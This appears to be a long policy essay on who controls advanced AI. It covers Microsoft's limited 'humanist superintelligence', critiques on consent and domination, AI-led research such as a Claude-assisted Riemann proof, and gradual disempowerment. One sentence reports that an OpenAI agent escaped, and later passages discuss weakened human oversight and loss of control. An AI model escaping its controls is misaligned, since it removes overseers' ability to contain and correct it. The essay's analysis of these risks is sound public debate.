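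### The case for control first, and the objections

The best argument for Suleyman's approach is that the public can control a system only if its operators can. The patients' panel could vote to restore the 5% threshold, but neither that vote nor a law would have any effect if nobody could change the system's behaviour. It therefore makes sense for developers to ensure first that somebody can stop the system, even while society is still arguing about who that should be.

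The approach also depends less on scientific progress than most alternatives. Suleyman wants AI to serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". Nobody can promise that, but a system with few permissions can do less damage if its values turn out to be wrong. Developers can also restrict permissions without having to measure intelligence, as OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence would require them to do.

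Suleyman raises the problem that competitors with less safe systems may move faster, and that their systems may operate more freely. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quoted Suleyman as calling acceleration at all costs a "crazy suicide mission". A hospital that has to answer for errors would probably prefer a limited system, but an army or a hedge fund might not.

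Suleyman replies that the leading labs should coordinate on safety, which would include disclosing to third parties how capable their models are, as he told Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief*. This only works if the other labs join. Microsoft is less exposed than most of them because it also hosts other companies' models, so it may still earn money when a customer leaves an MAI model for a less restricted one. That makes the limits cheaper for Microsoft to keep, but it also means they may not restrain the AI its customers actually use.

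Microsoft may also have commercial reasons for using the word "humanist". Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's earlier deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation". He announced his new team after the two companies had renegotiated, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the announcement as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up. Microsoft therefore began to promote limited superintelligence just as it became free to build superintelligence, and the "humanist" label may help it stand out after a late start. Nadella's advice not to depend on a single model also suits Microsoft's business, since it offers many models.

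The person who shared Suleyman's essay on LessWrong expected some readers to call it "safety washing" (talking about safety to look good), but thought it was an honest attempt to grapple with the future. It could be both honest and good marketing. The draft code is a better test than anyone's impression of Suleyman, because several of its rules are specific enough to check. From 2027, outsiders could see whether MAI models give up on tasks when success would break the rules, and whether Microsoft keeps those rules once customers complain.

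The objection that Suleyman says too little about democracy and ownership is harder to answer. In the November 2025 essay he asks whether developers are optimising for AI or for humanity, "and who gets to judge?", then turns in the next sentence to what Microsoft AI believes. He welcomes oversight and says he is open to talking with regulators and the public, but he proposes no institution through which people could overrule a company. He also expects AI to "increase wealth broadly" but doesn't explain how. If medical superintelligence made a diagnosis almost free, the savings could go to patients, to the hospital's owners or to Microsoft's shareholders, and any of these would be compatible with the essay.

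Microsoft could share power over the rules for its own models at any time. It gave the public six weeks to comment on the draft code, but it alone decides which comments to accept. It could have given patients' groups a binding vote on the rules for medical models. A defender could answer that an AI company should make safe products and leave the design of democracy to voters. That is fair for elections and taxes, but less convincing for rules that the company itself sets.

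## The case that these visions sideline human agency

Microsoft's draft code concerns who gives orders to an existing model. Some critics object to a few companies' earlier decision to build such models without asking anyone else. Others object to the kind of AI the companies chose, to the power the companies keep even if they use it kindly, or to the idea that people will agree on what AI is for. A reader can accept any one of these objections and reject the rest.

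### Whether to build it at all

James O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of inevitability removes a choice people would otherwise have. When tech leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". In his view, forecasts of AGI make it more likely to arrive because they attract investors and researchers and make governments reluctant to regulate. He adds that people who think AGI is coming anyway stop asking whether anyone should build it. A small group of technologists then makes the decision, and everyone else seems to have agreed to it.

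The philosopher Émile Torres makes the point about consent more bluntly in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026). Torres calls it a form of tyranny for AI companies to promise a flourishing democracy once superintelligence exists without asking people now whether they want it. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board. According to Torres, OpenAI never did this, and its board in September 2026 consisted mostly of current and former executives.

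Torres is less convincing about motives. Torres says Amodei and Altman want to become digital "posthumans", and quotes Amodei's remark that uploaded minds might help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". But Amodei made that remark in a list of possible dangers, and added that uploads carry risks he finds "disquieting". Torres attributes the two men's beliefs to "TESCREAL", an acronym for a group of ideologies including transhumanism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The argument about consent doesn't depend on the label, since a company that only wanted to cure cancer could still impose a dangerous technology on people who never agreed to it.

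Lovely (2026) makes the same argument in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, without the claims about motive. Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Lovely answers that any such process would start with the question of whether to build it. Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles Claude follows, but it asked them how they would change Claude, not whether Claude should exist. Anthropic alone decided what to do with their answers.

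In a partly fatalistic reply in January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or perhaps learned to control fire. This argument is weak because the transistor only made AI possible, and people still had to spend enormous sums to build AI. His point about enforcement is much stronger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no lab could risk slowing down alone, and that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.

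In a prisoner's dilemma, two labs would both rather slow down together than race. Each races anyway, because it can win the market if the other slows and would lose the market by slowing alone, so both get an outcome that neither wanted. An agreement solves the problem if someone can punish whoever breaks it. Amodei's claim that nobody could enforce such an agreement on authoritarian countries is therefore a political judgement, which may well be correct, and not a law of nature. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, also calls the belief in inevitable superintelligence false, though easy to hold when AI improves so quickly. Most countries have avoided cloning people, for example, although cloning offers no military advantage and powerful AI might.

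Amodei has since moved some way towards his critics. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice". He argued that the risks depend on the choices of developers and societies, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to. His best reply to his critics is therefore that when many companies and countries can build powerful AI, none can decide alone whether it will exist, but each can decide how carefully it trains, tests and releases its own models.

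In his June essay on policy, Amodei also explained why he hadn't asked for detailed laws sooner. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often can't foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily, and argued that lawmakers in 2023 and 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. But waiting can also make a technology harder to resist. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner's warning that once a technology is entrenched, people who resist what it requires get dismissed "as dreamers and fools".

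Neither reply explains why voters have had no say on an international slowdown. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) describes how companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government leaves the pace to the market, and both say the race with China prevents them from stopping. The lack of a referendum isn't damning by itself, since nobody voted on electricity or the smartphone either. But smartphone makers didn't warn that their product might endanger everyone alive. Lovely asks whether any public would vote to let AI improve itself, and many polls suggest the answer is no.

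### Which kind of AI to build

People who accept that someone will build AI can still argue about which kind. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that engineers can usually develop a technology in several ways, and that whoever chooses among these ways tends to serve their own interests. Early British factories made their owners rich for decades while most workers gained little. Workers did better later, when new machines created new tasks for them and when unions and the vote helped them claim a share of the gains. By Acemoglu and Johnson's reasoning, if a few companies choose how AI develops, society will probably get more automation than is good for most people.

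In "The Turing Trap" (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson explained why companies prefer to replace workers. Alan Turing's test is whether a machine can pass for a person, and AI researchers have long treated imitating people as the goal. A machine that imitates a worker competes with that worker, whereas one that does things no person can do may make the worker more valuable. Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, managers and policymakers all have too much incentive to favour imitation, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. He calls it a trap because workers who lose their economic leverage also lose much of their power to change their situation.

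An insurer with an AI that doubles the speed of its 100 claims handlers could keep 50 of them and offer the same service, or keep all 100 and have them visit customers whose houses have flooded. The software is the same in both cases. The first choice may raise profits sooner, even if customers and staff would prefer the second.

There is some evidence that it matters whether people use AI to automate tasks or to help them do the work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment fell for young Americans in jobs where AI is mainly used for automation, but not in jobs where it is mainly used as an aid. The same researchers' follow-up in August 2026 found no widespread displacement, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Such comparisons can't rule out other causes. In *Building Pro-Worker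 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor recommend AI that makes human expertise more valuable, especially by creating new tasks, and doubt that markets will produce enough of it on their own.

Some alternatives already exist on a small scale. O'Sullivan mentions unions that have negotiated clauses on management by algorithm, and Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that require collective consent for uses of their communities' data. He contrasts them with Amazon's warehouses, where handheld devices calculate the workers' routes and time their breaks. Those workers still have jobs, but they don't set any of the goals.

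Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of people acting collectively, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre goes further, proposing to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence while encouraging companies to build powerful tools that stay under human control.

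Amodei accepts part of the argument. He writes that AI companies can encourage their customers to do more with the same staff instead of the same work with fewer people, and that Anthropic is thinking about how. But he expects the market to produce both outcomes, and thinks that such steering only delays the displacement of workers. His reason, which resembles Mowshowitz's objection to Altman, is that AI is becoming "a general labor substitute for humans" and so will do the new jobs too. If Amodei is right, the path out of poverty that Acemoglu and Johnson describe may no longer work.

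This is a strong reply to anyone who expects history to repeat itself, but it is weaker against Aguirre, because it assumes that companies will build a general substitute for human labour, and Aguirre wants to reverse that decision. Some developers also treat the direction of AI development as a choice. Suleyman wants specialised systems, and Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything is not the future they want. General models move much of the choice from AI labs to employers, since the same model can teach a junior programmer or replace one. Governments could influence those employers through taxes and labour law. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that technology "bends toward money", and regulation affects which uses make money.

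### A kind master

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom implies that people who depended on AI might be unfree even if the companies chose well and their AI was safe, cheap and useful to everyone. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit revived the Roman idea that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. The master might never give an unwelcome order, but he could, so the slave has to keep him pleased. In Pettit's terms, one party dominates another if it can interfere at will in choices the other would otherwise be free to make, even if it never does.

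On this view, interference is acceptable when the people affected control it. A tax inspector takes people's money but has to follow laws that voters can change, and people can appeal to the courts. Pettit suggests that free people should be able to look one another in the eye without fear or deference, which requires more than being treated nicely.

A blind man might use an AI assistant to read his letters, manage his bank account and argue with his landlord. Even if the company that makes it has always treated him well, it could change what the assistant will do, raise the price or close his account tomorrow, and he would have no vote and perhaps no appeal. An economist who measured only his welfare would find that AI had made him better off, but would miss the company's power over him.

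Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, has applied related ideas to AI. He appeals to equality and collective self-government as well as individual freedom, so he isn't simply applying Pettit's theory. In *Power and AI* (2022), he argues that people who hold power over others must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they are the ones who hold it. Even Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance is uncomfortable when judged by who held the power. The purpose was admirable, but Anthropic had little authority from voters to make that decision, and a different company could have agreed to the Pentagon's terms with just as little.

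Amodei's call for a slowdown raises similar worries. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Lovely notes that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sat at the same table as the G7 leaders in June. In a February podcast interview, Amodei said that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow.

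In September CBS asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He was willing to consider "the right combination of governments", because one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He then said he didn't know about handing it over, but "some kind of joint governance" might be the right direction and would take years. Lovely concludes that Amodei would never accept being fully subordinate to any government. The interview doesn't quite show that, but Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive in one or two years, which could be before any joint governance is in place.

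Developers have two good replies. One is competition, which Altman and Brockman emphasise. A servant who can easily find another employer has less to fear from each one, and the blind man would be safer if he could move his data and settings to another assistant within an hour. But competition doesn't protect people who aren't customers, such as a job applicant screened by software the employer chose.

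The other reply is that Amodei wants the legal checks that Pettit's theory requires. Independent tests, limits on surveillance and a right to AI advice in disputes with the government would make power easier to contest. Much of this objection would disappear if legislatures passed such rules and could later tighten them against the companies' wishes, but until then the public mostly relies on the companies' good intentions.

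Pettit's theory also explains what is wrong with the "good" life that Amodei fears, in which an AI tells people what to do at every moment. Even if their lives contained no cruelty and few mistakes, the AI would dominate them if they couldn't overrule it or get rid of it, however wise it was. Aligning it with their interests would therefore not make them free. But the theory doesn't show that freedom outweighs everything else, and a person could still prefer such a life, perhaps after a long illness or a war.

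### Disagreement about ends

In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin said that when people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, and these are "capable of being settled by experts or machines". Berlin thought that people don't agree on ends and never fully will, because goods such as liberty and equality sometimes conflict and there is no single correct way to rank them. If he was right, even a perfectly informed society would need politics. A more intelligent adviser could tell people what they would give up under each option, but they would still have to decide which loss to accept.

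O'Sullivan similarly argues that people are qualified to debate whether the police should use software to predict crime even if they don't understand backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn. He regards surveillance, automation at work and the pursuit of AGI as choices about values. He wants citizens' assemblies to have real authority over contentious uses of AI, such as facial recognition in their own cities.

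Near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that many different attempts to imagine a good world lead "roughly here", to a world with renewed liberal democracy and far less disease and poverty. He has a point, since hardly anyone wants children to die of malaria. People with very different beliefs can also support the same institutions for their own reasons, as when Christians, Muslims and atheists all vote for the same hospital. John Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus".

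Agreement is harder when people must choose between good things. Imagine a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to a person's life and costs as much as a teacher's salary for a decade. One voter wants it for everyone over 60, another would rather pay for the teachers, and a third thinks older generations should make room for younger ones. An AI could make the treatment cheaper, which might end the dispute over money. This supports the developers' case, since technology sometimes resolves political conflicts. But even a free treatment would not address the third voter's objection, and a population that lived 20 years longer would have new disagreements, such as when people should retire.

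The four developers are a useful test of Amodei's claim. They have far more in common than four randomly chosen people would, and they agree about cures and cheap energy. But Amodei wants to protect liberal democracy, while Hassabis has publicly wondered whether something better might replace it. Altman wants everyone to have very capable AI, and Suleyman prefers systems with narrow limits. Their attempts to imagine a good world lead to roughly the same benefits, but to different views of who should be in charge.

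Amodei could fairly answer that he never asked AI to settle such disagreements and hopes it will help citizens find common ground. His essay isn't a plan for government by experts, but somebody still has to choose the rules AI follows when it helps them. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

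### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will lose control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations then adopt those products and change how they work. Hospitals and banks take the last step slowly, often for good safety reasons.

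Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability, or how well it performs tasks, from its power, or how much it can change in the world. Its power depends on the access people give it, so a highly capable model that can only draft letters has little power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI systems. If they are right, this further supports O'Sullivan's rejection of inevitability but gives Lovely less reason to fear a machine that makes people obsolete.

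The events of 2026 count against part of this view. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction barely holds. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, although the professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. The persuasion prediction looks doubtful, because AI has been more persuasive than both elite debaters and professional charity canvassers. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, but it does cost the donor money.

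Their claim about slow adoption has held up better. Models can now do much that most organisations don't yet use them for, which fits the lack of widespread displacement in August. Amodei agrees that slow adoption is "definitely real", but thinks it will only delay the disruption.

AI companies are the most important exception, because they adopt their own models immediately. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mainly because AI was doing a growing share of the research. She also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Caution in hospitals and banks doesn't slow that work, and people can't supervise a model well if they can't tell what it is doing.

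None of this proves that people will lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that companies can still limit what their models have access to, and OpenAI did cut its training off from the live internet after an agent escaped. But human control then depends on people choosing to keep it, sometimes at considerable expense. A bank can require a clerk to approve every loan that its AI recommends, but if the clerk has to get through 400 applications a day, they will probably sign every one with very little scrutiny.

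## Who directs research when AI does the science

The developers expect AI to do more good in science than almost anywhere else, and in 2026 it began to do some of the most skilled scientific work. They differ over who would choose the research questions. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that would also direct research, much as a professor does, and complains that people keep taking him to mean a tool that analyses data. A professor usually decides what the laboratory studies too, but Amodei doesn't say whether the AI would do so or whether someone else would assign it a disease to work on.

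Hassabis expects people to keep choosing the questions, at least for now. He told Manyika in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026) that for the next decade or so, scientists should think of AI as a tool, and hypotheses are "going to come from the human experts". He considers asking the right question the hardest part of science. AI couldn't yet, he said, come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. AI has since helped to prove that hypothesis, but his point still holds because a person proposed it, in 1859. His timetable seems less plausible, because in July he thought AGI was probably only a few years away, and by his own definition AGI could come up with such conjectures.

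Altman correctly predicted in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems that "can figure out novel insights". OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher, but Altman and Pachocki want people to keep "deciding what is worth doing". Suleyman also wants people to set the goals. But a goal can be as broad as curing cancer or as narrow as a single experiment, so a company could let people set the goals and still leave them very little to decide.

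### Returns to intelligence

Amodei bases his forecast on an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, because planes are the limiting factor. He asks the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a task, and how soon? He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", and lists five things that can limit them:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
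- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws and habits.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

He thinks the returns are high in biology because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of its progress. One is CRISPR, a method for editing genes. The same researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck, but successful laboratories also attract the best students and equipment. The discoveries also tend to come late. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. This delay is better evidence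 that biology was held back by the lack of an idea.

Amodei therefore guesses that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". It would end nearly all infectious disease, cut cancer by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, since too many experiments would have to work the first time. Altman has mused about doing a decade of research on AI itself in a month, which would be 120 times faster than now. Many experiments in that field run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for slow biological processes such as ageing in mice.

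Human constraints differ from the other four limits because getting around them can take a decision away from people. Amodei's examples include the legal requirements for clinical trials, and he hopes that AI will find ways around such obstacles "within ethical limits", for example by helping to create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. People's consent thus appears in his framework as something that slows progress, alongside chaos and the speed of light. That is understandable in a passage about speed, and he adds that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm anyone. But if a company moves its trials to a place with looser rules, the voters who wanted strict ones lose their say over those trials, whereas nobody loses anything when scientists learn to grow cells faster.

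### A ten-year drug project

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop. Scientists spend four of those years thinking, which includes choosing a target, designing molecules and analysing data. Experiments on cells and animals take two years, trials on patients take three and a half, and the regulator's review takes six months. If AI speeds up only the thinking, then:

total time = 6 years + (4 years ÷ speed-up)

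An AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the project to 6.4 years, and one that thinks infinitely fast cuts it to six. Biology sets some of the remaining time, such as how fast cells divide, but people control much of it. The company can stop funding the experiments, patients can refuse to join a trial or leave it, an ethics committee can block it, and the regulator can reject the drug. The stages at which patients and officials can refuse took 40% of the original ten years, but they take two-thirds of the remaining six. They will look like the main obstacle, and companies will want to shorten them.

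Amodei would answer that better thinking also shortens the other stages. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. A drug with twice the effect needs roughly a quarter as many patients. Amodei thinks a very effective drug might take about a year from start to finish. This way of speeding up trials takes no choice away from patients, since they can refuse to join a small trial as easily as a large one.

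Many projects can also run at once. But if AI designs a hundred promising drugs for the same rare cancer, there won't be enough patients to test them all. Whoever picks the five that go to trial will have far more power than when there were only five to test.

There are early signs of such a queue. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The same pattern appears in protein design, where engineers used to need months to design a small protein that binds to a drug target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude can now do the design, but two outside firms had to make and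 test the proteins, which still takes weeks.

### Choosing the problem

Directing research involves at least four decisions: which problem to work on, how to attack it, whether the result is right, and what to do with it. In the two best-known cases of 2026, people chose the problem. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He had secretly planned to work on it since his student days. In the other case, about 950 Claude agents found an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic had formed a group that spring to search DNA databases for unknown families of proteins, so people at least decided where to look.

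An earlier result is harder to classify. In August, Anthropic had Claude attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude failed, then turned to a different question and proved that a larger share of the zeros lie on that line than anyone had shown before, according to TechSpot. Anthropic called this an "unintended byproduct" of its request. Nobody had asked Claude that question, though a good graduate student might also switch questions when a problem proves too hard.

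AI companies now also choose some of the medical problems that get researched. Anthropic is running a drug discovery programme for neglected diseases that ordinary drug companies wouldn't pursue. R&D World reported that Anthropic framed the programme as a way to gain experience and credibility with the drug companies that buy its software. People with those diseases may benefit enormously, but they have no say in how long the programme lasts.

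In everyday research, AI has the most influence at the start. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analysed how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. Scientists working on a specific research question usually supplied the idea themselves, while those still exploring often asked AI to propose what to investigate. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), scientists asked ChatGPT for a research question in 23% of messages about ideas, asked it to improve an existing idea in 36%, and brought it a specific problem in 35%. These scientists had signed up for a free AI plan, so they are probably keener on AI than most. Even so, the findings fit poorly with Hassabis's expectation that hypotheses will come from human experts, because a suggestion at the exploratory stage can redirect years of work.

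This would matter less if AI suggested a wide variety of ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI had derived from their own papers. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced a "hivemind" of similar ideas. Reasoning models ranged more widely, but no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, which states that an expected effect doesn't exist. Evans also found that, across 39 million papers, null claims became much rarer and ideas narrower after the release of ChatGPT. Other changes in science could have contributed to this shift, and the wider range of ideas from reasoning models suggests that part of the problem may be temporary.

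Other studies point towards narrower choices. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a tilt towards safer questions. According to a summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and found that scientists use it most where it already performs well, not on the problems they call hardest. This can happen without anyone deciding to let AI set the research agenda. If AI makes one kind of question easy to answer, a scientist with a three-year contract will tend to ask that kind.

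### Choosing the method

People have given up more control over methods. Alpöge worked out a toy version of the Riemann problem and guided Claude to the right setting for the full one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Some crucial steps were in an area of mathematics he admits he has not mastered.

According to Anthropic, the person in charge of the August attempt mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 agents vet its approaches, according to Scientific American. Only the attempt that succeeded had guidance, from an expert, which suggests that human guidance still helped, though Claude may also have improved between the two attempts. Experts have also struggled to predict how fast this is changing. A month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that people and AI would solve the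 problem together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

How much people guided the enzyme search is disputed. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". This went well beyond what the company had been saying in February, when Jonah Cool, one of its life sciences leaders, expected agents to take over slow tasks so that people could make the discoveries (Fortune, 2026).

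Mario Rodríguez Mestre, whose team at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years, called Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he didn't allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic answered that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them.

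The scientists' "high-level direction" could have been broad or specific. A request for anything strange in viral DNA would have left nearly everything to the agents, while a request for repeated sequences beside a particular family of enzymes would have almost told them the answer. If Mestre is right, people did more of the directing than Anthropic's account implies.

Mathematicians have had a similar dispute with OpenAI. After its agents solved a major problem, Tristan Buckmaster asked whether work that he and Alpöge had done with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might have contributed. OpenAI said an investigation had ruled out any contribution from their recent use of Codex, according to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026). In both disputes, the company that announced the discovery also held the records that could show where the idea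 came from.

### Checking the result

Mathematicians can now leave much of the checking to computers. Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that four separate machine checks found no errors. He ran them with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But a computer can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have the small but essential job of making sure that this statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, so Rubinstein also explained why the theorems mean what they should.

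It doesn't give them an understanding of the proof. Alpöge released it before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He also generated a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he thought it inappropriate to publish "slop". Rubinstein is writing a readable guide with three AI systems, but his second draft, at 265 pages, still left thirteen hypotheses unproved. Understanding may come quickly, since a version of only 76,000 lines appeared within five days. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians who already knew the hypothesis was true crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to learn why from a talk by Jack Thorne, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reported.

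Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to find out in a laboratory what the new enzymes do. By early October nobody knew. Anthropic says human scientists perform all of its laboratory work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come from fields where verification is relatively fast. People will therefore probably keep control of checking longest where it is slow and physical, at least until robots can do it.

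In daily work, the scientists studied by Liao and colleagues asked AI for clarification, checks or revisions after only about a third of their requests, and more often when a task required more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, so the messages can't show how many they accepted unchecked. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that about 45% of those surveyed said the time they spent checking or correcting AI limited its value. More than a quarter had used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or ban this in peer review. If one AI writes a paper and another reviews it, the paper may get no human check.

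### Deciding on the use

When an AI company's staff make a discovery, the company has the first say in what happens to it. Alpöge finished on a Sunday night and messaged Amodei to ask whether he could announce the proof. He writes that "there was a constraint to respect" but doesn't explain it. The announcement came on November 20, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and Alpöge says that the cynical explanation for the timing is false. Mathematicians lost little by waiting a few days, but the company would have had the same power over a more dangerous result.

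The methods behind the proof may matter more than the theorem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, as expecting these methods to make AI very good at anything it can definitely test, including building better AI. Anthropic can decide whether to use them to build better AI, and there is no equivalent of a drug regulator to stop it. Decisions about the enzyme system will come later, since nobody can choose a use for it until somebody learns what it does.

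### Leading and following

Younger scientists have much less control than Alpöge did. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the answers of 268 graduate students and postdocs, all collected before the Riemann proof. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Of those who use AI for research, more than half dislike using it, yet more than 60% pay for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this spending mainly to fear of falling behind in publishing. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, but the payments are hard to dismiss. These mathematicians can still choose their problems and refuse to use AI, though many seem to think they would lose their chance at a career if they refused.

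In late 2026, people still set most of the research agenda, but increasingly they are the people with the most computing power and the most secure jobs. AI's role has grown fastest in choosing methods. In mathematics, people have also begun to study results that a machine has already established.

Some institutions are trying to keep people from publishing research they don't understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. In "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies", its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, even to find a proof, but a person remains responsible for the work. Each author can submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. In November the conference listed 1,665 submissions,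 about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, so reviewers may have little time to judge whether the person in the video understands the proof.

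## Political power when labour is no longer needed

If AI does the research, scientists lose some of their influence over science. If it does most other work too, people in general may lose influence over governments and companies. Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which has let people demand something in return. In 1918, after millions had served as soldiers and munitions workers in the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women. A government that could get the same work from AI would have less reason to meet such demands.

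In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. If people lose that leverage, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working", and he worried that this was already starting to happen. A small group could control policy through its wealth, without a coup, while elections went on as before.

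The argument assumes that AI will make most labour nearly worthless, and that political power depends on labour. Either assumption could be wrong.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They point out that people influence large institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by doing the work, so an institution that treats people badly enough eventually stops functioning. They think this protection is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever lived without it.

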